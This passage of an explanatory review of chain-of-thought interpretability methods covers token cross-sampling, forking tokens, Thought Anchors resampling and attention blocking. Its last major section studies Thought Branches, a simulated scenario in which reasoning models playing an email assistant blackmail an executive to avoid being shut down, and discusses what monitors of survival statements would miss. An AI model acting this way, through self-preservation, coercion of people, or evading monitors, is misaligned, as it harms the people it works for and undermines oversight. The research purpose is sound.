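| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

This is strong evidence, because redrawing tokens can't by itself explain the effect. If the trained model had redrawn those tokens, average accuracy would have stayed the same, so the change must come from the two models' different preferences at those points. Accuracy also moved gradually as the cap rose, so the gain depends on many choices rather than one decisive token. These accuracies apply to sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7, with at most 8,000 tokens per response.

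Accuracy collapsed, although the team reports that most of the base model's tokens were plausible and that many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced. If those tokens contributed to the collapse, a sentence-level judge like the one in *R2R* could accept a token that later derails the reasoning. However, each response contained dozens or hundreds of swaps, and the experiment didn't test them one by one, so some of the apparent synonyms may have changed only the wording.

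### What the switching rule guarantees

The paper also proves a bound for a version of cross-sampling that switches on KL. Suppose the second model takes over whenever the KL divergence of the first model's prediction from its own exceeds ε. By the chain rule, the sequence KL between the mixed text and the second model's text is a sum over tokens. Tokens that the second model draws add nothing, and tokens that the first model draws add at most ε each. Hence

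KL(mixed ‖ second) ≤ ε · E[N₀],

where N₀ is the number of tokens the first model draws.

With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 such tokens, the bound is 50 nats, and Pinsker's inequality is already uninformative at 2 nats. The true divergence is probably much lower than the bound, since the two models agree almost completely at most positions.

The guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table. It requires a switch at every position above the threshold, but those runs stopped switching once they reached the cap. They also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide when to switch, for which the paper's bound requires a different, weighted form. The evidence for a small set of important tokens therefore comes from the measured accuracies.

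### Resampling from every token

Cross-sampling requires two models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for points where a single model's text could have led to another outcome. They called a token at such a point a forking token, meaning that replacing it with a probable alternative greatly changes the distribution of what follows.

"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" starts from GPT-3.5's answer to a question, usually produced by greedy decoding. At each position of that answer, it takes up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and samples 30 continuations from each. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation. This gives a distribution of final answers for each candidate token. Averaging these distributions, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, gives one for each position. The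 measured effect is zero for a synonym that leaves the distribution unchanged, and also for a digression that always returns to the same answer.

In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on a certain day in 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia". After that, it almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. A less obvious fork occurred in a word problem whose answer is 21. After "weekly consumption", the model most often answered $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". Both answers are wrong, so a measure of task success would not have detected this fork.

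Bigelow and colleagues used 30 questions per task to test for abrupt changes in the distribution along each answer. They found at least one such change in 63% of answers on a task about joining letters, 43% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), 27% on grade-school mathematics and 0% on a coin-flip task.

They also estimated the chance of getting through an entire answer without sampling an alternative that would have shifted the distribution by more than a set threshold. The average was between 0.13 and 0.33 on the seven tasks. Small risks are enough to produce such figures: with a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the product of the risks from one, which would make this chance rise along the text. The falling curves fit the standard formula used here.)

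These numbers may make the distribution look more erratic than it is. The paper's equations weight each sampled continuation in proportion to its probability, but sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent. The probabilities of whole texts also differ by many orders of magnitude, so if the weights work as written, a few of the 30 continuations could dominate the distribution.

The method is also expensive. Each answer took about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time, so the study used only 30 questions per task. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics and identifies single tokens at which the chance of a correct answer collapses. It reports that deleting the first of these tokens generally gave better results than keeping it. Such a token isn't necessarily an error, and the model can still recover by correcting itself later.

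### The long-run value of a candidate token

Thirty continuations are enough to detect a collapse, but not a difference of a few percentage points. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured fewer positions more precisely. They define the long-horizon value of a candidate token as the probability of a correct final answer if the model writes that token and then continues normally. They then subtract the average value of all plausible candidates at the same position to remove the effect of the problem's difficulty.

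Their main data set has one position from each of 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. Nearly all the positions are among the 5% with the highest next-token entropy. For every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, the model wrote 128 continuations of up to 32,000 tokens at temperature 1. This came to 347,520 continuations, almost 700 per position.

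The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by at least 14.1 points at a tenth of positions. But much of that gap could be noise. With 128 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, an estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, so five equally good candidates would show an average gap of about 10 points. At a success rate of 90%, the gap would still be about 6 points.

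Yang and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain the variation. They simulated the data 5,000 times, assuming that all candidates at a position had the same value, and every simulation produced less variation than they had observed. Some candidates therefore lead to correct answers more often than others. The test doesn't measure how large the typical difference is, and 7.3 points is probably too high.

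### Whether entropy or divergence predicts which tokens matter

Low entropy can rule out a large effect on the outcome from resampling a token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, redrawing from the model's own distribution changes the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point compared with keeping that token. High entropy is much less informative, because the probability may be split between two synonyms.

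In the *R2R* data, the tokens that changed the line of reasoning had an average entropy 3.8 times that of all the others. But for most of the others, the two models predicted the same token, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy can distinguish tokens that change the reasoning from those that only change the wording. Entropy can also miss important effects of training. DAPO changed some predictions where the base model's entropy was low, while SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where it was high.

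Next-token divergence is more useful for comparing two models. Cross-sampling shows that the positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold together account for most of the difference in accuracy, but not that a larger divergence at one token means a larger effect on the answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest KL divergence between a model and its 3-bit version at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the smallest at mathematical and formatting tokens. The compressed model also wrote more of these hesitation words, which often begin a digression, and the paper's title implies that the extra thinking was unnecessary.

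Choosing between candidate tokens at a given position is harder still. Yang and colleagues took pairs of candidates whose estimated values differed by at least eight points and tested whether the more probable token also had the higher estimated value. Next-token probability had an AUC of 50.9% at high-entropy positions and 54.9% at intermediate-entropy positions, compared with 50% for chance.

A simple linear formula applied to the model's activations did somewhat better, with 58.7% at high-entropy positions. This figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and formula size. Yang and colleagues also used a formula of this kind to choose tokens during generation, at up to 64 high-entropy positions per text. On 100 problems they had not used to fit the formula, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3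 points). Always choosing the most probable token raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and choosing at random among the plausible candidates raised it by 1.6, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

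## Removing one sentence of a mathematical reasoning trace and resampling the rest

Bigelow and colleagues resampled from every token of fairly short answers. Reasoning models write much longer texts, so a sentence is a more practical unit. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed one sentence at a time from a model's chain of thought, let the model write the rest again, and measured how much the final answers changed. They call a sentence a thought anchor if it has an outsized influence on the answer or on the reasoning that follows.

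The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They covered 10 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 reasoning traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. The model generated 100 rollouts for each sentence, about 288,000 in total, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

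### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

Some earlier studies interrupted a trace and made the model answer immediately. Let Fᵢ be the distribution of answers when the model must answer right after sentence i. The forced-answer importance of sentence i is the KL divergence between Fᵢ₋₁ and Fᵢ, so a sentence scores highly if adding it changes the immediate answer.

Forcing an answer partway through a trace takes few tokens, but it leaves out the reasoning the model would still have done. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "Let me convert the number to decimal", followed by the conversion. The sentence is a plan and contains no result, so an answer forced just after it will probably be the same as one forced just before it. The answer changes only once the calculation has produced the number the model needs, so this method attributes the whole effect to the calculation.

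Resampling importance corrects this by letting the model finish its reasoning. Let Aᵢ be the distribution of final answers over 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends with sentence i. Then

resampling importance of sentence i = KL( Aᵢ₋₁ ‖ Aᵢ ).

In the rollouts for Aᵢ₋₁, the model writes a new sentence in place of the original and continues from there. A plan's score therefore includes the effect of the calculations it leads to. The calculations may score close to zero, because nearly every rollout carries them out once the plan is in place. Each batch of rollouts serves as the "after" measurement for one sentence and the "before" measurement for the next.

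Often, though, the new sentence is almost the same as the old one. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which the replacement Tᵢ differs in meaning from the original Sᵢ:

counterfactual importance of sentence i = KL( Aᵢ₋₁ given Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ ‖ Aᵢ ).

Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model to check whether a replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. The model turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. They counted the replacement as different if the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was below 0.8.

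A made-up example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose that 80% of rollouts are correct when the original sentence stays, and that every incorrect rollout gives the same wrong answer. When the model writes a new sentence, half the time it restates the same plan and still succeeds in 80% of cases. The other half of the time it proposes something else and succeeds in only 20%. The overall success rate without the original sentence is then 50%, and resampling importance is 0.22 nats. The filter keeps only the rollouts that propose something else, so the comparison is between 20% and 80%, and counterfactual importance is 0.83 nats.

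In the example, if the near-copies lead to the same answers as the original, including them can only bring the two distributions closer together, which lowers the unfiltered score. An appendix to *Thought Anchors* suggests the opposite, that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that the model tends to write again.

The unfiltered score is still the right one for some questions. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the correct answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that evaluates part of the expression may be logically necessary, since a substantially different step could have led to a wrong answer. But writing that step doesn't change the answer the model was going to reach, because it would have written something equivalent anyway. Resampling importance scores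 the step zero, while counterfactual importance may score it highly.

### How many bits are in 66666?

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, so the obvious answer is 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied most closely, the model starts with the obvious method and reaches 20 bits by sentence 8 (numbering from 0). From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model proposes calculating the number's decimal value and working out how many bits it needs. Accuracy then rises sharply, and this sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

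By sentence 33 the model has calculated that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and in sentence 41 it concludes that the answer is 19 bits. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model still answers incorrectly at that point.

*Thought Anchors* lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer, including "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". That sentence proposes the same plan as the original, which shows why the filter is necessary. One of the three that failed gave the first digit as 0110 in binary. Each replacement had only one continuation, so its success or failure could be luck. The score is an average over many replacements and doesn't establish the effect of any particular one.

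The trace also contains a long digression. After reaching 19 bits, the model flags the contradiction with its earlier answer, repeats the whole decimal conversion in sentences 46 to 58, and gets 419,430 again. The sentence that begins this check gets a positive score only if the check makes the model less likely to return to 20. It could well do so, since the model keeps going back and forth between 19 and 20 for some time. The rollouts are not all correct until after sentence 73.

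### Plans and doubts score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories by function to find out which kinds matter. Active computation, such as algebra and arithmetic, made up 32.7% of sentences, and recalled facts made up 20.1%. Another 15.5% were plan generation, and 14.0% were uncertainty management, which includes expressions of doubt and backtracking. Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance on average than computation and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same problems and settings.

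The filter leaves fewer rollouts for calculations than for plans or expressions of doubt, because the model mostly produces the same calculation again, whereas a rewritten plan or expression of doubt often differs in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable below about ten rollouts. With ten rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 rollouts. However, noise tends to inflate an estimated KL divergence, so a shortage of rollouts should make calculations look more important than they are and can't easily explain their low scores.

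A sentence's position may explain part of the difference. Sentences that set up the problem come about a tenth of the way through a trace on average and score fairly high. Statements of the final answer come about nine tenths of the way through and score lowest. Removing any sentence that late can usually change little, whatever the sentence's function, so a category's average score partly reflects where its sentences tend to occur.

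### Effects on later sentences

Outcome KL doesn't measure how a sentence affects the reasoning between it and the answer. To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues used the same rollouts to calculate sentence-to-sentence importance. For an earlier sentence i and a later sentence j, they compared the share of rollouts containing a sentence similar to j when i was kept with the share when i was resampled. The score is the difference between the two shares, so it measures a change in the rate of a behaviour and can be positive or negative.

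One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace, the model counts 187 fours and 98 eights and gets a difference of 89. There are actually 188 fours, because the model counted 48 page numbers ending in 4 instead of 49. The sentence that gives the difference raises the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. That remark raises the probability that the model will announce a step-by-step check by 0.32. Much later, the model decides to recheck the fours in the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly. This decision raises by 0.43 the probability of a sentence confirming the count.

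A series of checks can miss the mistake and still consist of strongly connected sentences. Each of these sentences would have an outcome KL near zero if the model was going to answer 89 anyway. The sentence-to-sentence score is therefore more useful than outcome KL for a researcher who wants to know why a model checks its work.

The smaller effects are less certain because, with 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.07. Bogdan and colleagues also describe four earlier sentences that each raise the probability of a particular doubt by between 0.06 and 0.12, and any one of these effects could be due to chance. They displayed the 32 most important sentences of this trace, which form 496 pairs, so a few differences of 0.14 or more would be likely even if no sentence had any effect.

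### Blocking attention to a sentence

*Thought Anchors* also describes a method that doesn't require rollouts. It leaves the text unchanged and blocks all later tokens from attending to one sentence. The model processes the finished trace once with that attention blocked and once normally. The KL divergence between the two next-token predictions, averaged over the tokens of a later sentence, measures how much that sentence depended on the blocked one. Each blocked sentence takes one extra pass, which scores its effect on every later sentence.

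Blocking attention to a sentence measures the effect on next-token predictions over fixed text, so it captures mainly direct effects. Suppose sentence 13 leads the model to calculate 419,430, and a later sentence uses that number. Blocking attention to sentence 13 leaves the number in the text, where the later sentence can still use it. Resampling measures the total effect, because without sentence 13 the model might never calculate the number.

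Bogdan and colleagues found links between sentences in the base-16 trace by blocking attention. The strongest run from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from 43 to 65. Sentence 12 is about whether a leading zero might affect the count, and sentence 66 gives leading zeros as a possible explanation for the discrepancy. A direct link across 54 sentences is plausible because the later sentence returns to the same idea. Sentence 13, which has the largest effect on the answer, isn't part of any link that Bogdan and colleagues single out.

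Over all 20 traces, the attention-blocking scores had a correlation of about 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence scores from resampling, so in a linear fit either score would account for about 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences close together. This would be expected if the scores differ mainly because one measures direct effects and the other total effects, since nearby sentences have less text between them through which an indirect effect could pass.

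The weak correlation could also have other causes. Both scores contain errors, which lower a correlation even between two measures of the same thing. Blocking attention also puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Distance alone could produce some of the agreement between the scores, since by either method a sentence usually affects nearby text more than distant text. The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but it does rule out using the attention-blocking score, which takes less compute, in place of rollouts to identify which individual sentences would change later reasoning.

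A third score, the attention a sentence receives from certain attention heads, led to the same conclusion about categories. These heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, which are more often plans, doubts and checks. But methods that give similar results for categories on average can still give different results for most individual sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average correlation of 0.22 with its total effects on later sentences, and 0.19 with its attention-blocking effects.

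Bogdan and colleagues also tested the receiver heads by disabling them and measuring task success over complete responses. On 32 problems, the intact model was correct 64.1% of the time. Disabling 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced accuracy to 27.7% if they were receiver heads and 37.3% if they were other heads from the same layers. Disabling 256 heads reduced it to 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, which are too close to distinguish. Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but the difference appeared only when the model was severely impaired.

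Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the attention-blocking scores on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. For each sentence of a trace, they deleted the earlier sentences that a method ranked as most important and measured how far the sentence's log probability fell. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes parts of the text one at a time and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in log probability. It did better than attention blocking in 19 of 20 comparisons. Some of this advantage is expected, because the test scores methods by the fall in log probability after deletion, which is also what AttriCoT measures. The test also keeps the rest of the text fixed, so it does not measure effects on the final answer.

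According to Wei and colleagues, the paper specifies taking the logarithm of each KL divergence to compute the original scores, but the published code omits this step. The version without the logarithm did better on grade-school mathematics problems for all four models, scoring 161 against 99 for Qwen3-8B. The test uses only the order in which a method ranks the sentences, so omitting the logarithm must have changed the rankings considerably.

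### When the removed idea comes back

The filter on meaning applies only to the sentence at the point of removal. If the model writes something else there and proposes the decimal conversion three sentences later, the rollout still counts as one without the original sentence. When most rollouts reintroduce the idea later, counterfactual importance is close to zero, even if the model could not have solved the problem without it. A low score may therefore mean either that the content is unnecessary or that the model is very likely to write it again.

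In mathematics, replacing a sentence often does not change the reasoning even briefly. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt, into solutions to MATH problems and examined the 128 characters on either side. The model continued without reacting in 32.3% of cases when it had written the inserted sentence for that position, compared with 9.2% when the sentence was handwritten. A replacement that fits naturally into the text is a more realistic alternative, but the model may also ignore it more easily.

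After a sentence is removed, its content can reappear later in the resampled text. *Thought Branches* handles this by removing the content repeatedly and counting the removals needed before it stops reappearing, a count called resilience. In the paper's simulated blackmail scenario, ordinary counterfactual importance was nearly the same for every category of sentence, and clear differences emerged only when the content was absent from the entire rollout. No comparable analysis exists for the 20 mathematical traces, so some of their calculations may score low because the model reliably writes them again after they are removed.

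### What counts as a different meaning

The 0.8 threshold is another possible source of error. Bogdan and colleagues chose it because it was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever the sentences mean. If a model mostly repeated itself, the median would be higher, and a threshold set there would treat smaller changes of wording as changes of meaning.

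Mathematical text is especially difficult for this method. "So the number would be 20 bits in binary" and "So the number would be 19 bits in binary" share almost every word, so an embedding model may well rate them as very similar, although only one is correct. It could also score two very different phrasings of the same plan below the similarity threshold.

If the filter mistakes paraphrases for different sentences, the score usually falls. In the made-up example above, suppose that one fifth of the replacements that pass the filter restate the original plan, which succeeds 80% of the time. The average success rate of the filtered rollouts then rises from 20% to 32%, and counterfactual importance falls from 0.83 to 0.54 nats. If the filter mistakes different sentences for similar ones, it discards them, which leaves fewer rollouts and makes the score noisier. Discarding them can also shift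 the score in either direction, because the remaining alternatives may not be typical.

*Thought Anchors* reports scores for one embedding model and one threshold. Macar and colleagues used a different embedding model and again set the threshold at the median, so the same similarity score could count as "different" in one paper but not in the other. Recalculating the scores at thresholds such as 0.7 and 0.9 would show how much they depend on the threshold, and would require no new rollouts.

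### Objections and conflicting results

Du and colleagues object to measuring importance by KL divergence at all, partly because it doesn't show whether a sentence makes an answer more or less likely. If there are only two possible answers, a sentence that raises accuracy from 30% to 70% and one that lowers it from 70% to 30% both score 0.34 nats. They instead use the signed change in the probability of one chosen answer.

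They also point out that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the KL divergence. Suppose half of all rollouts are correct with or without a sentence, but removing it changes the shares of two wrong answers from 10% and 40% to 40% and 10%. Counterfactual importance is then 0.42 nats, although task success hasn't changed. Such a shift is irrelevant to improving accuracy, but it matters for explaining why a model gave the answer it did, as in the fork between $3,528 and $504 that Bigelow and colleagues found.

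Evidence from models other than the original ones is mixed on which sentences matter. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to stop others from copying a model's reasoning, scored sentences in traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. It reports that many of the influential sentences were plans or reflections on the model's own reasoning. But it identified them by the attention they received from receiver heads, so it supports the attention result and not the rollout result.

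Du and colleagues did use rollouts, 50 per step, and got a partly different result. They looked for steps that clearly changed the probability of the response's own final answer by more than ten percentage points. In correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, such changes were most common at calculations and expressions of uncertainty. In incorrect responses, they were most common at statements of the final answer, the category with the lowest counterfactual importance in *Thought Anchors*.

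The two studies differ in model size, problems, how they divide the text into steps, and the score they use, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. The filter on meaning probably doesn't explain the result on calculations. Du and colleagues didn't use one, and leaving it out should make calculations look less important, since the model often writes them again. Model size is a more likely explanation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters probably makes more arithmetic errors than one with 14 billion, and if the outcome of a calculation is uncertain, completing it correctly can change the chance of reaching the answer as much as choosing the right plan.

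## Removed steps that come back: resampling in a simulated blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues devised resilience for cases in which a model writes an idea again after it has been removed. In *Thought Branches*, they examined traces in which a model, playing an office assistant, blackmails a manager who is about to shut it down. The traces include statements about survival, and they wanted to know whether these statements contribute to the blackmail.

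### The scenario

In the prompt, the model plays Alex, an AI system with access to company email at a fictional consulting firm. The session begins at 4:53 p.m. According to the emails, the firm will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement, and only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop this. The emails also show that Johnson is having an affair he badly wants to hide. The prompt gives the model a private scratchpad and tells it to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues adapted the scenario from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents act against the organisation that uses them.

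Macar and colleagues used four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence. A 50-sentence trace would need 5,000 rollouts, not counting those for repeated removal. They call this amount of computation the main limitation of their approach.

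A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigned each response to one of six categories: acceptance of the shutdown, professional appeal (arguing from Alex's value to the firm), deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. The scores depend on the accuracy of these labels and on where the categories are divided. For example, whistleblowing includes telling Johnson's wife about the affair, so a sentence that turns a threat into a disclosure counts as important, even though Alex uses the same secret against the same person in both cases.

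GPT-4.1-mini also labelled each sentence in the traces by function. The main categories were situation assessment, urgency, leverage identification (such as spotting that the affair makes Johnson vulnerable), plan generation, self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") and action execution, such as the text of an email.

### Removing the same idea several times

Deleting a sentence about the affair from the reasoning leaves the emails about it in the prompt, so a model working through its inbox will probably come across them again. A deleted plan can return in the same way if the facts that led to it are still there.

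Resilience measures this persistence. The procedure works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write the rest again.
2. Compare each new sentence with the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and find the closest match.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the content has returned. Add one to the score, cut the new text just before the matching sentence and resample from there.
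4. Stop when no new sentence passes the threshold, or after a preset maximum number of rounds.

Suppose we remove sentence 12 and its idea returns in sentence 17. We remove it again, and it returns in sentence 25. After a third removal, it does not return. The published pseudocode gives this a score of 2 because the content came back twice, but the paper's verbal definition counts the interventions needed, which would make the score 3.

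The threshold is again a median similarity, and a longer continuation has more sentences that could exceed it by chance. A sentence removed near the end of a trace also has little text left in which to reappear. Some differences in resilience between categories could therefore come from where their sentences usually occur.

The rollouts from which the content has disappeared supply a stricter importance score, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

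importance++ of sentence i = KL( A′ given Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i ‖ A ).

Here A is the distribution of outcomes when the original sentence Sᵢ stays, A′ is the distribution after resampling, and Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the new text. This score requires every sentence in the new text to differ in meaning from Sᵢ, while the ordinary score requires this only of the first.

If the model writes about a professional appeal for a while and then returns to the threat as often as before, the digression adds nothing to either score. Resilience can record the return, because the removed idea reappears later in the text.

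### Statements about survival

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, and their content disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. Plan-generation sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher. Macar and colleagues also report higher resilience and importance for sentences that identify leverage.

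If these numbers are in nats, then by Pinsker's inequality an average importance of 0.003 means that removing the content changes the blackmail rate by at most about four percentage points on average. Importance estimates this small are hard to separate from sampling noise. In a separate test, inserting statements about survival into the traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

The labelling rules make the result somewhat stronger. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label a sentence as self-preservation if it fitted both that category and another, and to label plans that emphasised survival the same way. The self-preservation category therefore probably includes some sentences that would otherwise have counted as plans, which should have raised its score.

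Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences work more as after-the-fact rationalisations than as causes. The experiment can't establish this, because the prompt still raises Alex's goals after every removal, and a model could pursue survival without writing about it. They call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. The experiment does show that, in this scenario, a monitor that looked only for the explicit statements would be looking at sentences with little influence on the blackmail.

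### Does selecting the rollouts bias the score?

The stricter score keeps only rollouts in which the removed content never returns. Whether it returns depends on text the model writes after the intervention, so these rollouts may differ from the others in other ways too. Ordinary counterfactual importance largely avoids this problem because the model samples each replacement sentence at random after the same prefix, and rollouts with different replacements are therefore identical up to that sentence.

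Social scientists face this problem in their experiments too. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that dropping observations based on something the treatment could have affected distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, allowing researchers to condition only on the text before the changed step.

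A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that after we cut a sentence about the affair, the model takes a hostile approach in half the rollouts and a cooperative approach in the rest. Hostile rollouts mention the affair again 90% of the time and end in blackmail 80% of the time. For cooperative rollouts, both figures are 10%. If mentioning the affair has no effect of its own on blackmail, the blackmail rate is 45% with or without the original sentence.

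The correct importance is zero. But nine tenths of the rollouts that never mention the affair are cooperative, and only 17% of these rollouts without a mention end in blackmail. Comparing 17% with 45% gives an importance of 0.18 nats, about 60 times the highest value reported for self-preservation.

Repeated removal can avoid this error. When a hostile rollout mentions the affair, this method cuts the text at the mention and lets the model continue, rather than discarding the rollout. The rollout's approach remains hostile, and in the example the blackmail rate would stay at 45%.

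The procedure in *Thought Branches* both removes content and selects among rollouts. The formula excludes a rollout if the content is still returning when the maximum number of rounds is reached. It also excludes rollouts in which an earlier, looser match remains, which can happen because the pseudocode cuts at the closest match instead of the first one.

This bias should be small for self-preservation, because resampling removes the content easily and few rollouts need to be excluded. The bias would probably also raise the importance score, if rollouts that don't mention survival are less likely to end in blackmail for other reasons. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the low importance of these sentences.

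The finding that plans have high importance is less certain. Plans are more persistent, so more rollouts may be excluded. The result is also partly true almost by definition, because a model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Johnson is unlikely to send him a threat. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated but equally persistent sentence from the same position and measure how much the outcomes change.

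### Where the replacement sentence comes from

In resampling, the model generates the replacement, whereas many earlier studies inserted sentences written by hand. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. Each sentence they inserted by hand was an expression of doubt or ethical concern, a question, a pause, or a mention of a possible consequence or an alternative, any of which might deter the model.

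The on-policy insertions came from sampling many possible next sentences from the model at the chosen position and keeping those with the intended meaning. The off-policy insertions were written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. The table gives the share of insertions that had each kind of effect on the text immediately around them.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
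|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that position | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

Models ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. The difference in final outcomes was much larger. Most off-policy insertions changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while some on-policy insertions eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

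The local effects don't explain this difference well. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in 64.7% of cases and resampled ones in 67.4%, which is nearly the same. Many of the changes after handwritten sentences may have been digressions, with the model later returning to the threat. (The local measure covers only about 20 words on either side of the insertion.)

A change of plan can also make harmful behaviour more likely. In one trace, the model was considering the passcode needed for the wipe when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to exploiting Johnson's affair. Such cases can cancel out the helpful changes of plan in an average.

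Resampled sentences may work better than handwritten ones partly because they are more relevant to what the model has just written. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" is an objection to the model's last idea, whereas a handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. Macar and colleagues also let an AI agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones, so high probability alone doesn't make a sentence as effective as a resampled one.

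### How an unnatural edit distorts the measurement

In Macar and colleagues' explanation, off-policy text triggers error correction. The model treats the inserted sentence as irrelevant or as something it didn't write, so it ignores or overrides it. The researcher sees little change in the outcome and concludes that the content is unimportant, even though the model might have acted on the same content if it had generated it itself.

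*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides evidence that models react differently to their own text. Across several families of models trained as assistants, the entropy of next-token predictions was three to four times lower on text the model had written than on other text. In a comparison of answers to the same prompts, the effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Text that a large model didn't write therefore makes it less certain of what comes next, regardless of the text's content.

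A model may react to an edit without mentioning it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while a model was writing its answer. In all 19 models tested, the tokens that followed became less predictable, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats on average, yet the models mentioned the substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models could detect edits to reasoning they were in the middle of writing. They did only modestly better than chance, and sometimes worse. Researchers therefore can't confirm that an edit was natural by checking that the model didn't comment on it.

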